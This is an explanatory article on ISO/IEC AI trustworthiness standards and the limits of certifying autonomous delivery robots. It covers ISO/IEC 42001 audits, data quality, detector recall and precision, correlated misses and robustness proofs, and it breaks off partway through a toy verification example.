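# ISO/IEC standards for AI trustworthiness and the certification of autonomous systems that act on the physical world

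## What the standards cover and what certification means

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary technical standards. Since 2018 they have run a joint programme on artificial intelligence, whose documents now cover vocabulary, management, risk, data, testing and safety. Companies can already be certified against one of them, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. It is much less clear whether these standards can support certification of an autonomous system, meaning a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person deciding each action. Examples include driverless cars, walking robots and autonomous delivery vehicles. People who share a pavement with such a machine are affected directly by what it does, and only indirectly by how the firm that built it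 is managed.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines "autonomous" more narrowly than most people do. According to the comparison of definitions in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, the standard treats a system as autonomous if it can change its own intended domain of use or its own goal without outside control. A driverless car that stays in its mapped city and goes where the passenger asks would not qualify. The standard's term "AI agent" is closer to what most people mean by an autonomous system. SIST's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2026), the Slovenian edition of the standard, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment" and acts to achieve its goals.

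### Who writes the standards

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is responsible for these standards. JTC 1 is the joint committee of ISO and IEC on information technology, and SC 42 is its subcommittee on artificial intelligence. SC 42 first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). National standards bodies vote on the standards, and the experts they nominate draft them.

SC 42 writes AI standards and advises the other ISO and IEC committees that build AI into their own fields. For physical machines, this advice matters at least as much as the standards SC 42 writes. ISO lists formal liaisons between SC 42 and the committees on robotics, machinery safety, intelligent transport systems and conformity assessment, each of which keeps authority over its own subject. Another committee, ISO/TC 22, covers road vehicles, and in March 2026 it registered a preliminary project for a multi-part standard, *Road Vehicles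 — AI Safety*. Because other committees control these subjects, SC 42's catalogue is unlikely to contain a complete standard for a driverless car.

### Document types and the family

This family includes three of the document types that ISO and IEC publish. An International Standard gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for some activity, according to ISO's guide to its publications. Committees issue a Technical Specification when the technology is still developing or when members cannot yet agree on a full standard. People can use it immediately, and the committee may later turn it into an International Standard. A Technical Report contains survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art, and is meant to "inform rather than specify requirements".

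An auditor can only audit against requirements, which ISO and IEC documents express with the verb "shall". ("Should" marks a recommendation.) A Technical Report contains no requirements. The other two types can contain them but often do not, so an International Standard is not necessarily something that anyone can certify against. ISO/IEC 23894, for example, is an International Standard that consists of guidance. The planned ISO/IEC 42007 also consists of guidance. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), a working draft of that standard, states that it has no "shall" provisions.

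| Group | Document | Purpose | Type | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and trustworthiness | ISO/IEC 22989 | Common AI terms and concepts | International Standard | Published 2022, corrected 2025; amendments under way |
| | ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Survey of threats to trustworthiness and of countermeasures | Technical Report | Published 2020 |
| | ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Definition of trustworthiness and its characteristics | Technical Specification | Published 2022 |
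| Management and risk | ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an organisation's AI management system | International Standard | Published 2023 |
| | ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risk | International Standard | Published 2023 |
| | ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on people and society | International Standard | Published 2025 |
| | ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for bodies that certify against 42001 | International Standard | Published 2025 |
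| Data and testing | ISO/IEC 5259 (series) | Data quality for analytics and machine learning | International Standards; part 6 is a Technical Report | Published 2024 to 2026 |
| | ISO/IEC 24029 (series) | Assessing the robustness of neural networks | Part 1 Technical Report; part 2 International Standard | Published 2021 and 2023 |
| | ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring the performance of machine-learning classifiers | Technical Specification | Published 2022 |
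| | ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | International Standard | Published 2023 |
| Functional safety and control | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Survey of AI in and around safety functions | Technical Report | Published 2024 |
| | ISO/IEC TS 22440 (series) | Requirements and examples for AI in and around safety functions | Technical Specification | In preparation; part 3 at committee-draft stage in April 2026 |
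| | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Technical Specification | Published 2024 |
| Certification schemes | ISO/IEC 42007 | Guidance on designing certification schemes for AI systems | International Standard | Draft; with ISO members for enquiry in mid-2026 |

National catalogues are a poor guide to the status of international standards. For instance, BSI's *ART/1* committee page shows ISO/IEC 42001 as withdrawn since March 2026, but that entry is for a British edition, and the international standard remains in force.

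Among the finished documents, the clearest auditable requirements are in 42001, 42006 and part 3 of 5259, and all three concern how an organisation works. The material most directly about moving machines is less mature. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective functions, such as an emergency stop, working correctly when needed. SC 42 has so far published only a report on it, ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Its successor, TS 22440, is to supply requirements that engineers would apply together with the existing functional safety standards, according to the scope in DIN's *Functional safety and AI systems*. The proposal for TS 22440, as BSI records it, was made because the existing general standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems such as autonomous vehicles and mobile robots. In April 2026 ISO/IEC had only just closed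 the comment period on the draft of part 3 of TS 22440.

### Trustworthiness

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), the text of TS 5723, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". An advisory group of ISO/IEC JTC 1 arrived at this definition by comparing how earlier documents had used the word. According to a note to the definition, verifiability includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. A robot that never hurts anyone is therefore not trustworthy in this sense if its maker cannot produce evidence of why it doesn't.

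Trust differs from trustworthiness, since passengers can trust a car that is not trustworthy. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an identical reprint of TR 24028, defines trust as a user's or other stakeholder's degree of confidence that a product will behave as intended.

ISO/IEC names fifteen characteristics of trustworthiness: accountability, accuracy, authenticity, availability, controllability, integrity, privacy, quality, reliability, resilience, robustness, safety, security, transparency and usability. A system is controllable if a human or another external agent can intervene in its functioning. It is reliable if its behaviour and results are consistently as intended, and robust if it can maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances. A robot that works every day in the same dry warehouse may therefore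 be reliable without being robust. The 2020 report listed only twelve characteristics, without accuracy, controllability or robustness.

The list of fifteen characteristics is open. It begins with "for instance", and under a note, the choice of characteristics depends on the context, sector and product. ISO/IEC 22989 has headings for explainability, predictability, and bias and fairness, none of which is on the list. There is no scale either, as TR 24028 places levels of trustworthiness outside its scope. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) builds on the TS 5723 definition and points out that TS 5723 and the management and risk standards typically do not prescribe a unified set of operational metrics across types of AI system.

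A certificate of "trustworthiness" would therefore have no fixed meaning. Someone has to choose which characteristics count for a given machine and define a measurable requirement for each. For a delivery robot, "robust" might mean that in 99 of 100 trials on wet paving, the robot stops at least half a metre short of a person who steps into its path. An inspector can test this, but someone must decide separately whether those thresholds are strict enough, because these vocabulary documents do not set them.

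The term "trustworthiness" is also ambiguous because the ISO/IEC definition applies to organisations as well as to products, services and data. Two people can agree that "the system is trustworthy" when one means the company's procedures and the other means the brakes on its robot.

### Two meanings of risk

"Risk" has the same problem, and it causes more practical trouble. ISO 31000, the general guideline for risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad. The objectives can be financial, environmental or related to health and safety, according to a note in an earlier ISO vocabulary, reproduced in InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009*. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) describes the scope of ISO 31000 as risk faced by organisations, and says each organisation can adapt the guideline.

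Product safety engineers use "risk" more narrowly, only for harmful outcomes. They define it as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm, as in the dictionary entry IEC's *risk* (2013). The definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide for people who write safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm.

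Suppose a delivery robot has some chance of knocking over a pedestrian. If the operator buys liability insurance, its own risk in the ISO 31000 sense falls, because an accident now threatens its finances less, but the risk to the pedestrian does not change. If the operator instead halves the robot's speed, the pedestrian's risk falls, but the operator's may well rise, because slow deliveries endanger its commercial objectives. The two meanings of risk come close together if an organisation makes the safety of bystanders one of its objectives, but the ISO 31000 definition does not require it to do so.

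Standards writers noticed the difficulty early. BSI's risk vocabulary, *PD ISO/IEC Guide 73:2002* (2002), refers readers to Guide 51 for safety matters. The AI documents are less consistent. TR 24028 takes its definition of risk from ISO 31000 and its definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", from Guide 51, and the safety definition cross-references the risk definition. Read literally, these definitions make a machine safe when it is free of intolerable effects of uncertainty on objectives, and the text does not specify whose objectives. A certifier who uses the document has to substitute Guide 51's definition of risk.

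### Conformity assessment

Conformity assessment is the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. ISO/IEC 42007 takes this definition and the related terms from ISO/IEC 17000, the basic vocabulary of the field. A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation. The object of conformity is whatever the requirements apply to, which can be a product, process, service, person or organisation. A scheme is the set of rules that names the objects, identifies the requirements and sets out the method of assessment. The assessment ends with attestation, which is the issue of a statement that the object fulfils the requirements.

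TR 24028 distinguishes verification, which confirms that a system fulfils its specified requirements ("the system was built right"), from validation, which confirms that it fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use ("the right system was built"). If a certification scheme's requirements omit something the intended use demands, an assessor can apply them without error and correctly certify a machine that is unsuitable for that use.

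Who makes the assessment also matters. A first party is the developer or provider, who declares that its own system conforms. A second party has a direct interest in the system, such as a supermarket chain that inspects a robot before ordering five hundred. A third party is independent of both. ISO/IEC uses "certification" only for assessment and attestation by a third party.

Accreditation is a check on the certification body itself. An accreditation body, usually one per country (UKAS in the United Kingdom), assesses whether a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular line of work. Accreditation applies to the certifier, never to the machine, and is specific to a type of certification. Two standards for certifiers cover the different types.

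ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems. Their auditors interview staff, read procedures and sample records to check whether an organisation does what the management standard requires. The certificate names the organisation and the activities it covers, and normally runs for three years, with repeat checks, called surveillance, at least once a year. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services. To certify a product, assessors test or inspect it against requirements for that product, and the certificate names the product. A firm can hold a management system certificate without anyone outside the firm having tested its robot.

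The drafters of 42007 disagreed about how much weight management certificates should have in a scheme for AI systems, according to their notes. Some held that management and product certificates together give the strongest basis for trust. Others replied that many product schemes already assess the maker's management system, so a new label for the combination would only confuse the market. A third group wanted no reliance on management requirements, because the organisation sets its own objectives and carries out its own risk assessment, and the result may fall short of what other people would accept. That last objection seems right about a management certificate on its own. It has less force against the combination, because the product requirements supply a standard that the firm did not choose. A one-off product test also gives little assurance about later software updates unless somebody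 checks how the firm makes its changes.

### Physical machines in open surroundings

Most of this vocabulary would apply equally well to a program that sorts job applications, but machines that move among people differ from such a program in two ways.

Human review, a standard safeguard for AI in offices, comes too late when an autonomous system causes immediate physical harm. A reviewer can reverse a scoring program's wrongful rejection after a complaint, but not a collision. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so even a remote supervisor watching live has very little time to intervene. Protection has to come from functions in the machine that work at the moment of danger.

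The surroundings are also open-ended, so engineers first limit them by defining an operational design domain. This is the set of conditions in which they intend the system to operate, including places, speeds, weather and traffic. The term comes from automated driving but suits other machines just as well. A delivery robot's domain might be the pavements of one mapped district, in daylight, above freezing, at walking pace. A certifier can check much about this boundary, such as whether the robot detects snow and stops.

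The difficulty remains inside the boundary. An open environment is one whose possible situations nobody can list in advance. A pavement is open in this sense, whereas a fenced robot cell in a factory is nearly closed because its designers decide what enters it. If an engineer describes a pavement scene by ten features, such as light, surface and number of people, and allows each feature five values, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.8 million, combinations. These may still omit a dog on a long lead or a child crouching behind a bin.

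Conformity assessment needs stated requirements, and a specific requirement can cover only the situations its writers foresaw. A more general requirement, such as avoiding unreasonable risk to pedestrians, can cover other situations, but no finite set of trials can prove that a system meets it. The maker must instead offer a long record of operation or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Assessors must use judgement to evaluate either one, and they have few agreed instruments for autonomous physical systems. Raza and colleagues left embodied robotics and real-time control out of their evaluation framework because sufficiently mature instruments for those domains do not yet exist.

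## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying the organisation that makes or uses AI

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what an organisation must do to manage the AI it makes or uses. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved the same text as a European Standard in March 2026, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). This approval does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act. European committees have prepared a separate document, EN 18286, for the Act.

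Suppose a company makes delivery robots, runs 200 of them on the pavements of one city, and decides to apply for a certificate.

### What the company has to set up

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. They share their layout with ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), so a company certified to either one already has much of the structure in place.

Under clause 4, the company works out which laws apply to it, what role it plays (here it both builds and operates the robots), who its interested parties are and what they require. It then decides which of those requirements its management system will address and which parts of the company it will cover. Our company might include the team that trains its perception software and leave out the department that uses a chatbot to answer job applicants.

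Clause 5 concerns top management, which must adopt an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities.

Clause 6 matters most for safety. The company must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable AI risks, assess its risks against them, and decide how to treat the unacceptable ones. The assessment must cover consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the company, so a firm that counted only its legal costs would not conform. Designated managers then approve the remaining risk. The company must also set objectives that are consistent with its policy and measurable "if practicable". But the standard sets no maximum level of risk, and it lets each organisation choose between the broad and the narrow meaning of "risk".

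The remaining clauses cover putting the plan into practice. Clause 7 covers staff competence, communication and document control. Clause 8 requires the company to carry out its plans, control what it buys from suppliers, and repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes occur. Clause 9 requires it to measure its performance, audit itself and present the results to top management. Under clause 10, the company must correct any failure to meet a requirement and consider whether to remove the cause.

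### The controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, which are measures for keeping risk in check.

| Group in Annex A | Controls | What one of them could mean for the robot company |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Managers review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | People have a way to report concerns about the robots |
| Resources | 5 | The company records the data, tools and staff skills it relies on |
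| Impact assessment | 4 | The company documents what the robots could do to pedestrians |
| AI life cycle | 9 | The robots keep event logs whenever they are in use |
| Data | 5 | Training images have to meet written quality requirements |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | A pedestrian can report harm |
| Use of AI | 3 | Staff keep the robots to their intended use |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Contracts divide responsibility between the company and its camera supplier |

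The company doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls. It first determines which controls its risks call for, then compares its list with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed a necessary one. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The company can leave a control out if, for example, its own risk assessment found it unnecessary. It can also add controls of its own.

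For pedestrians, the most important control is probably the one on verification and validation. A company that adopts it must define how it tests its AI system and specify criteria for using those tests. Annex B, which gives implementation guidance, suggests that the evaluation plan could include "acceptable error rates". In one illustration, an organisation chooses the F1 score, a single figure that combines missed detections with false alarms, and then sets the value its system should reach. The annex doesn't suggest a value, but it advises organisations to consider expert recommendations and how well people or older technology perform the same task. This advice is sensible, but companies may modify or replace the guidance without justifying this in the statement of applicability.

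Annex B of the standard lists self-driving cars among the systems whose malfunctions can kill or injure, and recommends that organisations consider both good and bad outcomes. Annex C gives autonomous driving as an example of an environment complex enough to make performance uncertain, which is a source of risk. Neither passage includes a test. Annex D recommends managing safety for the system as a whole rather than separately for its AI, and describes integration with the relevant sector's management standards as "essential". However, Annexes C and D are informative, so an auditor cannot enforce them.

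### Risk management and impact assessment

Clause 6 requires a risk assessment and an impact assessment but leaves most of the method open. Two other standards supply methods, and both contain only guidance.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition of ISO/IEC 23894, covers risk management. It follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds guidance on AI in some places but not others. For the principle that risk management should be structured and comprehensive, for instance, the entry is "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". It advises organisations to seek dialogue with diverse internal and external stakeholders because AI can have far-reaching effects. Annexes list common objectives and sources of risk, and show where risk management fits into the life cycle of an AI system.

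ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), starts from the people a system affects. It covers when to make an assessment, who approves it and how to set thresholds for sensitive uses. It also has headings for unintended uses, the complexity of the surroundings, directly affected parties, system failures and foreseeable misuse. A robot company that worked through these headings would have to think about wheelchair users, children who climb on the robots, and the crowd outside a stadium.

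Suppose the impact assessment shows that a stalled robot can block a dropped kerb and force a wheelchair user into the road. The company must consider this in its risk assessment. If the risk exceeds the company's criteria, the company must choose a treatment, such as a rule that robots wait only in marked places. It lists that rule as a control in its statement of applicability, and an auditor can ask for evidence that the robots follow it.

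ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to have an impact assessment process that covers intended use and foreseeable misuse, to document the results and to repeat the assessment at planned intervals. The company can conform without following ISO/IEC 42005, provided it meets those requirements in some other way. But if it writes 42005 into its own documented procedures, it has to follow those procedures, because auditors check against them too.

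ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves a separate safety assessment optional, with only a note that an organisation can require one where its AI is critical to safety.

### From application to certificate

ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* from India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) sets out both sets of requirements in a checklist for certifiers seeking accreditation. ISMS-AC's *Overview of the AIMS conformity assessment scheme* describes Japan's scheme, which also includes bodies that certify individual auditors.

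In its application, the robot company states the scope it wants, its sites, the processes it outsources and any consultant who helped it. The certifier then checks that it is itself competent to do the audit. It must also ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, which limits the freedom clause 4 appears to give the company in choosing its scope. If the company left out the staff who supervise its robots remotely, the certifier should object.

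The audit has two stages. In the first, auditors study the documents, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and judge whether the company is ready. The certifier reviews their report before letting the audit continue. In the second, auditors examine whether the management system works in practice. Part of the stated objective is "to confirm that the client adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures".

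Auditors work from samples and must include a disclaimer about this in their report. They might pick five software releases from the past year and ask for each one's test results and signed approval. They are allowed to watch the company test a robot, but no rule requires them to put one on a pavement and measure how far from a person it stops. The company can ask to withhold confidential material such as source code or raw data. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit cannot take place until the company grants access.

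A failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity and has an acceptable plan to correct any minor one. If the certifier cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision on certification.

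If audit evidence suggests an immediate and significant risk, for instance to safety, the team leader must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier. The clause does not require anyone to warn the public, and the certifier must keep what it learns about a client confidential unless the client has made it public or the law requires disclosure.

The certificate lists the company, its sites and the activities in scope, and identifies the version of the statement of applicability on which it is based. It must also state that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services as certified. The robot company can put the certification mark on its website, subject to the certifier's rules, but not on a robot or its packaging.

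### Who the auditors are

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), the text of 42006, sets minimum qualifications. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work with AI systems;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
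- experience from ten audit days or three management system audits within the past five years.

A team leader must have taken part in three audits against 42001. Few people could meet this condition at first, so audits against the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 count instead for up to two years after the year of publication.

None of these minimums concerns robotics or safety engineering, but the team as a whole must have knowledge that fits the client's technical area. The standard gives automated vehicles as an example of such an area. Together, the team members must be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system. They may bring a technical expert, who works under an auditor's direction. The certifier defines the knowledge each area requires, so two audits of the same robot company could differ considerably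 in how closely they examine its engineering.

The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier may not advise its 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits under any name, or outsource audits. It must have insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. This cover is for damage from a client's breach of its organisational obligations under 42001 and, according to a note, is not product liability cover. The certifier's policy may therefore not pay a person injured by a certified robot.

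### Surveillance and renewal

The first surveillance audit takes place on site within twelve months of the certification decision, but it need not cover the whole system. Auditors look at the company's internal audits, its handling of complaints, its progress on earlier nonconformities and any changes since the last visit. The certifier can also arrange an audit at short notice, for example to investigate a complaint. In the third year a recertification audit covers the whole system again, and if the company passes, a new three-year cycle begins.

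The certifier must suspend a certificate if the management system persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or if the company refuses to be audited as often as required. Suspension makes the certificate temporarily invalid, usually for no more than six months. If the company doesn't resolve the problem by the certifier's deadline, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

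This timetable suits an organisation better than software. The company must tell its certifier without delay about anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, new key staff, new sites and major changes to processes, but not a new version of a product. If the company updates its robots every month, it may deploy a dozen versions between two visits. Clause 8 still requires it to reassess its risks when a change is significant, but the company decides which changes are significant, and an auditor may see the records only months later.

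### Suprema's certificate

Suprema, a South Korean security technology company, obtained a 42001 certificate for AI in physical products in July 2026, according to *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026). The certificate covers the AI that Suprema uses for biometric authentication and identity verification in its BioStation and BioEntry series and its BioStar platform. An accredited third party examined the company's policies, accountability structures, risk controls and oversight practices.

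The product names in this scope show which of Suprema's AI activities the management system covers, not that anyone certified the products. As Lagonsin points out, the standard assesses how an organisation governs AI, not how well a product performs. The certificate therefore does not show a building owner how often a Suprema device admits a stranger or locks out an employee. Suprema's chief executive, Hanchul Kim, said that customers need to know their AI is "not only accurate, it is also governed responsibly and verified independently". The certificate supports the part about governance, but establishing accuracy requires testing the devices.

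Access control is also an easier case than a delivery robot, because a door reader stays in one place and does one narrow task, while the robot has to navigate around whatever is in the street. A certificate with the scope "AI for navigation in delivery robots" would leave much more unknown, even if the audit were just as thorough.

### From "certified" to "safe"

Suppose our robot company sets a weak target of at most one collision with a person per 1,000 kilometres. Its fleet covers 40,000 kilometres a month. The company includes injuries in its risk assessment, classes bruises and minor falls as acceptable, and has the right manager approve the remaining risk. It logs every collision and reviews the figures each month. The actual rate is 0.8 per 1,000 kilometres, or 32 collisions a month, so the company has met its objective and has the records to prove it.

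A rival with the same mileage aims for no more than one collision per 100,000 kilometres. It has two, or fewer than one a month on average, and nobody at the firm has investigated why it missed the target. An auditor can record a nonconformity against the rival for failing to act on its own results. The first company may therefore have fewer nonconformities on its audit, even though it hits 40 times as many people.

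An auditor would have some grounds to challenge the weak target. If the law set a stricter limit, the company's objectives would have to take it into account, although ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit. If the company's policy promised that its robots would not hurt anyone, the auditors would have to point out the inconsistency. They could also object if the risk assessment ignored the chance that an elderly person breaks a hip. But a company that avoids these mistakes can keep its target, because 42001 contains no figure that an auditor could compare it with.

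Certification might still make firms safer on average, even if it guarantees nothing about any one of them. Regular reviews could lead managers to notice collisions they would otherwise miss. Simply comparing certified and uncertified firms would not show whether certification improves safety, because careful firms may be more likely to apply. A useful study would track injuries per kilometre at the same firms before and after certification, and at similar firms that never applied. Results from older standards would apply only in part, because ISO 9001 covers quality and ISO 45001 covers the health and safety of a firm's workers, while most people a delivery robot might hit do not work for the firm.

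The best argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is that later assurance depends on the processes it requires. A laboratory's test of a robot means little if the company cannot show which software the robot was running and whether the robots it ships run the same version. Investigators also need event logs to reconstruct a collision. ISO/IEC 42006 explains in its introduction that a 42001 certificate can form part of a product certification scheme, where the certifier can reuse it to avoid duplicate testing. Such a scheme still needs product requirements from another source, starting with how reliably the robot must detect a person.

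## A pedestrian detector tested against the technical standards

The robot company's camera takes ten images a second, and a neural network draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each person it finds. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training the network on example images instead of writing rules. Nobody can tell from millions of parameters whether the network will detect a crouching child, so the company has to measure what the network does. ISO and IEC documents cover most of what the company might measure, from the training images to the effect of camera noise, but none of them gives a pass mark for a pedestrian detector.

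### The images

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), the final draft of ISO/IEC 5259-2, covers how to describe and measure data quality. CEN approved the published text without changes in May 2025, and that edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists 23 data quality characteristics. Accuracy, balance, diversity and representativeness matter to a pedestrian, while some others, such as portability, hardly do. If 95% of the people in the company's images are standing adults, the data will be badly balanced even if every label is correct.

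The company selects the characteristics and measures it needs, then writes requirements with quantitative or qualitative acceptance criteria that suit its use of the data. It could require at least 2,000 images of wheelchair users and wrong labels on no more than 1% of people, which an auditor can check by counting, but it could also require only "a sufficient variety of pedestrians", which almost any dataset would meet.

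Representativeness is the hardest characteristic to check because the auditor has to compare the images with what the draft calls the target population, the population about which the project wants to draw conclusions. Unlike a bank's customers, the things that appear on a pavement are not listed anywhere. The company can film randomly chosen streets at random hours and compare the footage with its training images, but rare sights will probably be missing from both.

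An experiment with traffic signs gives some idea of how much this matters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes networks that Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan trained on photographs of German signs. The network that did best on German signs classified about 96% of them correctly, but only 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese ones, even after the researchers had removed the types of sign with no German counterpart. People vary far more than traffic signs, so a pedestrian detector might lose more accuracy.

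Part 3 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), sets requirements for managing data quality, and the certification company SGS offers certificates for it. However, part 3 defines no detailed process, methods or metrics. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a certified firm can follow a good procedure and still have too few pictures of children.

### Misses and false alarms

TS 4213 covers the performance of the trained network. In ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), a miss is a sample that the network wrongly classifies as negative, here a person it takes for background. A false alarm is the opposite error, such as a lamp post it takes for a person. Testers combine the counts into two figures:

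- recall = people found ÷ (people found + people missed)
- precision = people found ÷ (people found + false alarms)

Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each box, and the company decides how high the score must be before the robot reacts. Suppose the test images show 1,000 people. At one setting the detector finds 990 of them and raises 20 false alarms, so recall is 99% and precision 98%. At a more cautious setting it finds 998 but raises 400 false alarms, so recall rises to 99.8% and precision falls to 71%. The robot then has fewer collisions but often stops for objects such as lamp posts. TS 4213 describes curves that show this trade-off across all settings, but the company has to choose which setting to use.

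It also has to choose the metric, and according to ISO/IEC the right one depends on the use case. Overall accuracy would be a poor choice here, because if 100 out of 10,000 image patches show a person, a network that never detects anyone is 99% accurate.

TS 4213 is stricter about how to run the test. Test images must not overlap with training images, and developers must not use information from the test set to adjust the network's settings. An auditor can check both rules. However, different photographs may still show the same person. ISO/IEC illustrates this problem with a program that tells native from non-native Spanish speakers. If recordings of one speaker are in both the training and the test data, the program can score well by recognising the speaker. The solution is to keep each subject in only one of the two sets. Our company should split its data by person, and probably by street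 and day.

TS 4213 doesn't fully fit a detector, because it covers classification, and a detector must also draw a box in the right place around each person. Testers commonly count a person as found if the overlap between the network's box and the correct one is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A robot that steers around people's feet may need a stricter rule. ISO/IEC is preparing a successor to TS 4213, which was published in 2022.

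ISO/IEC 25059 also helps the company decide what to test. It is a quality model, a structured list of the qualities an AI system can have. It classes robustness as part of reliability, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). The company can use the list to find omissions in its specification, but it has to set the target values itself.

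ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 covers methods for testing AI, which SC 42 is now developing further in its 42119 series. Testers can compare inputs with outputs (closed-box testing) or design tests from the program's internal structure. With AI, they often don't know the right output for a new image, but they can use metamorphic testing. For example, they can mirror an image and check that the network finds the same person on the other side. They can run a million such checks without labelling any images. The company, or whoever writes the certification scheme, must again decide how many failures are too many.

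### Ten images of the same person

These measurements usually treat each image separately, but a collision depends on the whole encounter. Suppose a detector misses a person in 1 image out of 1,000, and the robot takes ten images as it approaches. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the person in all ten is (1/1,000)<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>−30</sup>. At a million encounters a day, the expected wait for one such failure would be far longer than the age of the universe.

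Suppose instead that, out of every 1,000 people, the detector finds 999 in every image and never finds the remaining one, who wears a grey poncho against a grey wall. The miss rate per image is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of ten misses in a row is now also 1 in 1,000. In a million encounters, the robot would miss about 1,000 people entirely.

Let *p* be the chance that the detector misses a particular person in any one image, and suppose that chance does not change during the encounter. The ordinary miss rate is the average of *p* over all people, and the chance of ten misses in a row is the average of *p*<sup>10</sup>. If the average of *p* is 0.001, the average of *p*<sup>10</sup> can lie anywhere between 10<sup>−30</sup>, when *p* is the same for everyone, and 10<sup>−3</sup>, when *p* is always either 0 or 1. Even partial correlation between misses can keep this chance high. If only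 half of the misses come from people the detector never finds, the chance of ten misses in a row is still about 1 in 2,000.

Real detectors fall between the extremes. Strong correlation seems likely, because images taken a tenth of a second apart show the same coat in the same light.

Correlation between images also reduces a test's effective sample size. If a detector finds the person in every one of 3,000 independent images, the tester can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But if the 3,000 images show 300 people ten times each, and the detector either always or never finds a given person, the test contains only 300 independent observations. A perfect score then supports only a miss rate below about 1 in 100 at the same confidence.

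The company can deal with much of this by setting its requirement per encounter, as the share of people the detector misses in ten successive images. The recall formula still works if the tester counts encounters. A second sensor, such as a laser scanner, helps only to the extent that it detects people the camera misses.

### Proving that small changes do not matter

Dirt, noise and changing light slightly alter the camera's images, and a robust detector should still detect pedestrians despite these changes. Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029, a Technical Report, surveys ways to assess this robustness. Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove statements about a network mathematically. Statistical tests can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but ISO/IEC notes that proving it requires some form of formal analysis.

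A toy network shows how such a proof works. Its only input is the brightness *x* of one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One neuron computes 2*x* and another computes *x*. The network subtracts the second from the first, then subtracts 0.1 to get a score, and reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. At a tested brightness of 0.6, the score is 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the network reports a pedestrian.

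1. The engineer states a property: the network still reports a pedestrian, so the score stays above zero.
2. The engineer chooses a region around the tested input. Here brightness may change by up to 0.2 in either direction, so it runs from 0.4 to 0.8.
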